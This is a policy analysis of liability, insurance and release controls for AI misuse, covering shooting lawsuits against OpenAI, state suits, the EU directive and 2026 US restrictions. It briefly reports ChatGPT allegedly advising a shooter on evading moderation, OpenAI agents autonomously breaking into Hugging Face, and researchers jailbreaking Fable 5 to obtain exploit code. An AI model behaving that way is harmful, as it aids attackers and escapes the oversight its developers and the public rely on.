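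OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Its employees discussed calling the police but decided against it. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it does not have a therapist's duty to warn. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. An earlier press report said that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on 3D-printing guns.

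According to OpenAI, the shooter received a series of cautious answers, then wrote that she disliked the new model and would switch to other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This account helps OpenAI's defense, but it is a rare documented case of a dangerous user leaving because of a safeguard, as expected under the argument's fourth premise.

OpenAI knew about the danger because it monitored its users, and the plaintiffs can use that knowledge against it. If courts held developers responsible only for threats they had noticed, a developer could reduce its liability by monitoring its users less carefully. A duty to monitor would remove this incentive, though users would lose some privacy.

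OpenAI similarly argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned before the 2025 attack at Florida State University (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack and has told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

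### The suits by Florida and California

State governments can seek remedies that individual victims usually can't. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June 2026, with claims that include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably endangers the public. The state is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Suing an executive personally puts the executive's own money at risk, even if the company goes bankrupt.

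California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face. The case tests how much care a developer owes the public when it runs dangerous models, though the state's main claims are public nuisance and deception, not negligence. It does not test whether a developer is liable for a user's crime, because the OpenAI agents acted on their own. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

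Both remedies could help against misuse. A court order can require a safeguard before a disaster, and taking away profits reduces what a company gains by neglecting safety. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If judges accepted that as an excuse, a dangerous practice would become harder to challenge as more companies adopted it.

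### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) imposes product liability without proof of fault. Member states must apply its new rules to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Inside Privacy confirmed the deadline in August and notes that the rules cover software, including AI. Some countries may miss the deadline, since only about a third had published draft laws by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

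Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. These rules should help victims who cannot inspect a model. The directive also prevents a company from reducing its liability because a third party contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a security flaw in its product.

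The victim still has to show that the product was defective, and the directive does not settle whether a model is defective because it helps a criminal attack someone else. A court might decide that the public is entitled to expect basic safeguards against misuse, or that a model worked as intended if it did what its user asked. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can claim for death, injury, psychological harm and damage to private property or data. A company that loses money in a cyberattack has to rely on other laws.

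The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services, as many open-weight developers do.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but shelved it in February 2025, according to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025). Fault-based claims therefore remain mostly a matter for national law.

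### Bills in Congress

Several American bills would expand developers' liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties, including victims of misuse, to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

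Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. No text had appeared when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the bill in September. A House draft would also override state laws, for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Such bills could reduce developers' liability or leave it much the same, depending on whether people could still bring ordinary negligence suits under state law.

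A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers from many lawsuits over AI errors in the work of professionals such as doctors and lawyers, provided the developers published certain information about their models. The bill mainly addresses accidents rather than misuse.

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that do not pass by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing new bills that cover company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

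### Punitive damages for uninsurable risks

Ordinary damages cannot deter developers from risking a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller incident shows that a developer took an uninsurable risk. These damages would reflect the catastrophe that could have happened.

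Suppose a weakness in a model's safeguards creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer would pay almost none of it. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of leading to a failed attack that does $10 million of damage. If courts added $1 billion in punitive damages after each failed attack, the developer would expect to pay $100 million a year for the larger risk, and would have a reason to fix the weakness.

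The proposal faces legal and practical obstacles. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the ratio in this example is 100 to 1. Courts can consider the harm that might have occurred, which would help Weil's proposal, but they would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The first serious incident could also be the catastrophe. A developer with $500 million could not pay a $1 billion award, which is one reason Weil also wants compulsory insurance.

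### How insurance can restore the incentive

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay every year, through its premiums, for the risk of a disaster whose damages it could not afford. Suppose the law required the developer with $500 million to carry $2 billion of cover. An insurer that charged only its expected losses would charge $40 million a year without the safeguard and $20 million with it. The $20 million saving would justify spending $10 million on the safeguard, whereas the threat of the developer losing its own assets did not.

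Lower premiums can reward a developer for using a safeguard only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in use. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the developer saves nothing by being careful, and may have less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer pays the damages. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to make its customers safer outweigh moral hazard.

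Insurers have sometimes made the activities they cover safer. American car insurers funded research on crash safety and lobbied for mandatory airbags. The specialist insurer of American nuclear plants employs engineers to inspect them and bases its premiums partly on their findings. In other cases, insurers have found it cheaper to help customers avoid lawsuits than avoid harm. Some cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information about a breach out of court.

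Trout finds that insurers do more to prevent harm when they specialize in one industry, write large policies or are owned by their customers. They also do more when they have little competition, since a rival is then less likely to take a customer after they have paid to make that customer safer. Strict liability helps because it leaves less to argue about in court. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers a whole industry might discourage better safety standards, because customers who failed to meet them would be easier to sue.

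Crime is hard to insure against. Criminals change tactics, so past claims may be a poor guide to future ones, and when one company improves its security they may attack another. If two developers have different insurers, neither insurer gains much from a safeguard that sends criminals to the other developer's model. An insurer that covered both developers would pay whichever model the criminals used, so it would want both to adopt the safeguard.

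### What insurers exclude

Developers can't currently buy much of this cover. When Trout reviewed the market in late 2025, few policies explicitly covered AI-specific risks. Brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the small losses seen so far, such as those from false information or copyright violations. But insurers were adding more exclusions as losses grew, and Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

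Insurance covers even less of the damage from large disasters. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single claim. A developer sued over an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would therefore probably have to pay most of the damages itself, and might not be able to.

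Insurers have reason to be cautious because they have few court rulings or past losses from which to calculate a premium. They often enter a new market by selling small policies and seeing what claims follow, but one claim from a catastrophe could ruin them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, affordable terrorism insurance largely disappeared until the US government intervened. Trout therefore thinks that meaningful cover for AI catastrophes will not appear unless the law requires it.

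### Two kinds of compulsory insurance

The details of that requirement would matter a great deal. Trout expects a broad mandate to achieve little and favors a narrow one.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophic risks |
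| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude many risks | Insurers cannot exclude risks such as biological weapons or infrastructure failure |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers from outside the company |
| Expected result | Insurers compete on price and wait for claims | A specialist insurer studies the risks in advance |

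Banning developers from buying insurance from their own subsidiaries matters because large companies would otherwise insure themselves, and a subsidiary would have little reason to challenge its parent. Trout expects insurers to refuse to voluntarily cover much more than $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, and have the government threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if developers don't form one. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and return any surplus to them. But it would have to discipline the same companies that own it, and they might prefer lenient inspections as long as no disaster occurred.

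Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in such a mandate. He acknowledges Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's objection that insurers will struggle to tell which AI companies are riskier, as they have with cybersecurity. He replies that an insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular protection, as cyber insurers do with customers who don't use multi-factor authentication. It can also charge more to companies with larger operations, which would discourage rapid expansion even if it did not reward better safeguards.

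### Objections to relying on liability

Liability can discourage useful research. By the standard of Choi and colleagues' model, a developer liable for 60% of the harm from a biology model but capturing only 5% of the benefit would be too cautious. It might withhold the biology model from researchers who need it, or refuse even more of their requests.

Lawsuits in the 1980s led several vaccine manufacturers to leave the American market. In 1986, Congress restricted such suits and created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines. A similar fund for AI would compensate victims without long trials, but if it were financed by a flat charge, careful developers would pay as much as careless ones. Trout thinks such funds are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

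Compulsory insurance would also be a heavy burden on small companies. Insurers told Trout that a policy of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of its limit each year. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, more than a third of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 million. As with audits, limiting the requirement to frontier developers would avoid this but leave out some dangerous models.

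Pushing some small companies out of a market can be beneficial. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) found that when Texas required oil and gas producers to buy bonds against environmental damage, about 6% of them left the market immediately. Most were small companies with poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply afterward. But AI startups are not necessarily more dangerous than large developers, and losing startups could leave the largest companies with less competition.

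The most serious objection to relying on liability for catastrophic misuse is that damages come after the harm. Money cannot undo a pandemic, and the people who neglected the safeguard may have left the company by the time anyone sues. If the annual chance of disaster is 2%, an executive who stays for three years has a 94% chance of leaving before one happens. Insurance premiums and court orders like the one California wants can burden a company before any disaster, but victims can claim damages only afterward.

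## Rules that bind every developer

Liability makes a developer pay for more of the harm, but its customers can still move to a rival with fewer safeguards. A common rule, which binds every competing developer, takes away that option. In the worked example with a rival, the rule cuts the cost of the safeguard from $40 million a year to $10 million, because neither company can gain customers by leaving the safeguard out.

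This explains why a company might ask for regulation. A developer that cares only about profit won't adopt the safeguard alone unless it bears more than 80% of the harm, but it gains from a common rule if it bears more than 20%. If its share is between 20% and 80%, it would want a law that imposed the safeguard on everyone, even though it wouldn't adopt it alone. A developer that bears less than 20% would oppose the law, so the companies with the least reason to prevent misuse would also lobby hardest against it.

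Breaking a rule also has to cost a developer more than following it. A developer that bears 5% of the harm gains $37.5 million a year if it drops the safeguard while its rival keeps it. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $75 million, far above the maximum in any of the three American state laws. Liability makes a common rule easier to enforce. If it raised the developer's share of the harm to 60%, the developer would gain only $10 million by dropping the safeguard, and a fine of just over $20 million would be enough.

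### Minimum safeguards, tests and licenses

The simplest rule for all developers sets a minimum safeguard, as the new federal policy on synthetic DNA does for suppliers. It can require a method, such as a classifier for questions about biological weapons, or a result, such as blocking 99% of the attacks in a standard test. An inspector can easily check for a method, but the method may soon be out of date. Requiring a result lets developers look for cheaper ways to achieve it. It could also lead them to compete for customers by refusing fewer legitimate requests, since they all have to block the attacks anyway.

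Such a rule needs an agreed measure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The comparison with existing tools has the same problem as marginal risk, because if a careless developer releases a model that can do the same things, jailbreaks of other developers' models score lower too.

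A rule can also require a period of testing before release. In the earlier example, a 14-day wait that bound only one developer cost it $42 million. A 30-day wait would cost it $90 million and a 90-day wait $270 million. Any of these waits would cost a developer much less if its rivals had to wait too. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft US order in May gave the government up to 90 days of early access, some industry officials wanted 14, and the president signed a version with 30.

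Under licensing, a developer cannot release a model until a regulator approves it. This protects the public more than a testing period does, because the regulator can refuse, but it also gives officials a great deal of power over companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that licensing will become "a tool of political power" for later administrations. It prefers that developers voluntarily share new models with CAISI, the government's testing center, a few weeks before release. But a developer that volunteers for a longer test still loses time to one that doesn't, which a common rule is meant to prevent.

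### Speed limits

A speed limit restricts how much a developer can scale up a technology in a given time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how to set one when nobody knows whether the technology is safe. In the paper's model, a firm can raise the level of a technology but never lower it. Scaling further increases society's gains if the technology is beneficial and its losses if the technology is dangerous. People can learn which it is by scaling up, which may do permanent damage, or by waiting, which delays the benefits.

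The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it escapes some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. It may also know things the regulator does not. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology itself, using only its own information. It caps the firm at that speed and adjusts the cap as new evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays within the cap.

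Suppose the next step up would bring society $10 billion if the technology is safe and cost it $40 billion if it is dangerous. Ignoring the value of waiting for more evidence, society should take the step only if the chance of danger is below 20%. A firm that captured the whole gain but bore a fifth of the harm would take it at any chance below 56%. A regulator that put the chance at 30% would forbid the step, and one that put it at 10% would allow it. If the firm held back even though the step was allowed, it must have had private evidence that the chance was above 56%, so waiting was also better for society.

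Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this reasoning holds generally. Under the cap, whatever the firm learns in private and however much it likes to gamble, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. No other policy in the model, including a tax, has a better worst case. They call the cap robust for this reason, but it isn't necessarily the best policy in every case. If the firm privately put the chance of danger at 30% while the regulator put it at 10%, the firm would go ahead and the cap would not stop it.

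Their other main result concerns regulators who change their minds. A firm may ignore a rule that it expects the government to soften later. Of the policies with the best worst-case outcome, only the adaptive speed limit would never give a regulator reason to replace it partway through, so it does not depend on a promise to keep it in place.

The guarantee holds only if the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society is. A developer that faced heavy liability for a biology model but captured little of its benefit might be too cautious, and a cap cannot make it go faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also has only one firm, so it does not account for rivals. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they thought the world might still be some distance from needing any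 such policy, since more powerful AI had not caused significant harm.

The closest practical equivalent for misuse would be a legal limit on how quickly a developer can widen access to a new model. It would restrict open-weight developers most, because they give everyone access at once and cannot take it back. Amodei also wants legal speed limits, but his are meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. They would do little to stop a criminal from using a model that is already on sale.

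### The American release controls of 2026

The United States has no federal law that requires any of this. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models," based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't mention biological weapons, and it states that it does not create a mandatory license. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the president would have needed authority from Congress to create one lawfully, and that the order cites no such authority.

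Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted cyber defense partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

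A report by Amazon researchers triggered the directive. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. After two weeks of tests, the company reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic was arguing from marginal risk, and its argument was good on the facts it reported. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

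Anthropic restored access on July 1, after training a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The government obtained a stronger safeguard in under three weeks, but only from one company. During those 19 days, Anthropic's customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's position corresponds to the $40 million cost in the worked example, rather than the $10 million cost.

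OpenAI also faced limits when it launched GPT-5.6 on June 26. It had expected to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit access to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limits lasted about two weeks. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models early, which developers had previously decided themselves. A White House official responded that the administration does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

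### Licensing without published criteria

The administration completed its framework for covered models in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In November it refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what remains unknown, including which models the framework covers and who has seen it.

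The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case against these controls. The think tank, which is on the political left, argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat that makes "voluntary" requests hard to refuse. It accepts that restricting the models may have been legitimate, but objects that a president with this power could secretly hold back one company's model while letting a favored competitor's go ahead. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure and court review.

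Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry would welcome a return to Biden-style regulation.

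Secrecy also undermines the economic reason for a common rule. A developer is more willing to adopt a safeguard when it knows its rivals must do the same, and it can't know this if the government doesn't publish the criteria. It also can't tell which safeguards would satisfy officials, so it may put its effort into staying on good terms with them instead. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. But it could publish the thresholds, deadlines and appeal process without revealing the questions.

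### Rules that favor large companies

Large companies may shape a rule so that smaller ones cannot meet it. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

The worked example shows why the suspicion is reasonable. A developer that bears 5% of the harm loses $7.5 million a year under a rule that binds it and its rival equally. But if the rival left the market because it could not afford to comply, and the developer made more than $7.5 million from the rival's customers, the developer would want the rule even if it cared nothing about misuse. A company's request for regulation is therefore weak evidence of its motives.

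The consultation on the White House framework adds to the worry. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the rules were large, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. But the framework doesn't seem designed to destroy open-weight rivals. Nothing in it restricts open models once released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

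A better way to guard against regulatory capture than exempting open models would be to apply the rule to any model that exceeds a published danger threshold, whoever made it, and to have the regulator rather than the largest companies design the tests. The government could also pay for small developers' tests, since the cost would otherwise fall hardest on them.

### Delays for defenders and patients

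A rule that keeps a model from criminals for a month also keeps it from everyone else. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first partners, it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. The model was also better at biology than its predecessor, but biologists had to wait two weeks for it because of a concern about hacking.

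These delays can lead to deaths. If a model would save 1,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, a 30-day review would result in about 82 additional deaths. The review would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an attack that killed 10,000 people by more than 0.82 percentage points, but nobody can reliably measure such a small change.

A rule can reduce the harm from delay by giving defenders access first. Officials approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations on June 26, five days before Fable 5 returned to the public. If defenders get a model a month before attackers do, they can use the time to find and fix their own weaknesses, so the delay helps them. The executive order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A launch limited to about 20 partners can't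 reach many of them. Anthropic was also still negotiating access for its foreign partners at the end of June, although hospitals outside the United States need protection just as much.

### Developers abroad

The most common objection is that an American rule would not bind Chinese developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory.

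A rule with gaps can still help. Suppose both American developers in the worked example must run the safeguard, and each loses $10 million of profit to a foreign open-weight model. The safeguard then costs each of them $20 million, half of what it would cost a developer acting alone. If half of the blocked misusers also switch to the foreign model, the safeguard prevents $25 million of harm instead of $50 million. Even if the country counts all the profit that goes abroad as a loss, the safeguard is still narrowly worth having.

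A government can also bind foreign companies that want to sell in its market, as the European Union does. Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also weighed putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would effectively bar American access without a license. Such measures would affect businesses far more than criminals, who can secretly run a downloaded model.

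Chinese developers also face rules at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that in 2023 China dropped a plan to require licenses for all generative AI services but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content controls. Officials recently announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document from September 2026, added loss of control to its list of risks.

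The companies' record on misuse is thin but improving. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, becoming the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks. Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. DeepSeek hired outsiders to test whether V4 Pro could escape human control, which is a different danger from misuse. These steps, along with Moonshot's reduction of its model's hacking ability, make it harder to claim that Chinese companies would exploit every American safeguard. But they are mostly voluntary, and the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in November added little on misuse. Trump said they had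 agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

The United States is also trying to slow its rivals down. Since November 19, 2026, a rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips overseas that they could not import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. A slower rival would give American developers more time for testing. But the rule requires no safeguards on the models Chinese companies release, and a developer short of computing power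 may spend less of it on safety.

Abiri questions whether a country gains anything lasting by regulating less. The case for weak rules rests on three assumptions: that developing AI faster for a time produces a durable lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that the benefits of the lead outweigh the dangers of rushing. On the first, he cites Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although American AI companies attracted nearly 12 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2024. Ideas spread through published research, open models and staff who change jobs. On the second, he cites a review that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

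The figures are old, and users' preferences are a poor measure of dangerous skills such as hacking. Anthropic's account of its Mythos-class models suggests a lead of about eight months in that skill, which is long enough to matter. People who expect AI to speed up its own development would also say that a lead of a few months could soon be much more valuable than it was in 2025. Still, a 30-day review would use up only about an eighth of an eight-month lead. If rivals will have the same capability within a year regardless of the rules, a country may gain more by using its lead to fix vulnerable software than by trying to extend that lead by a month.
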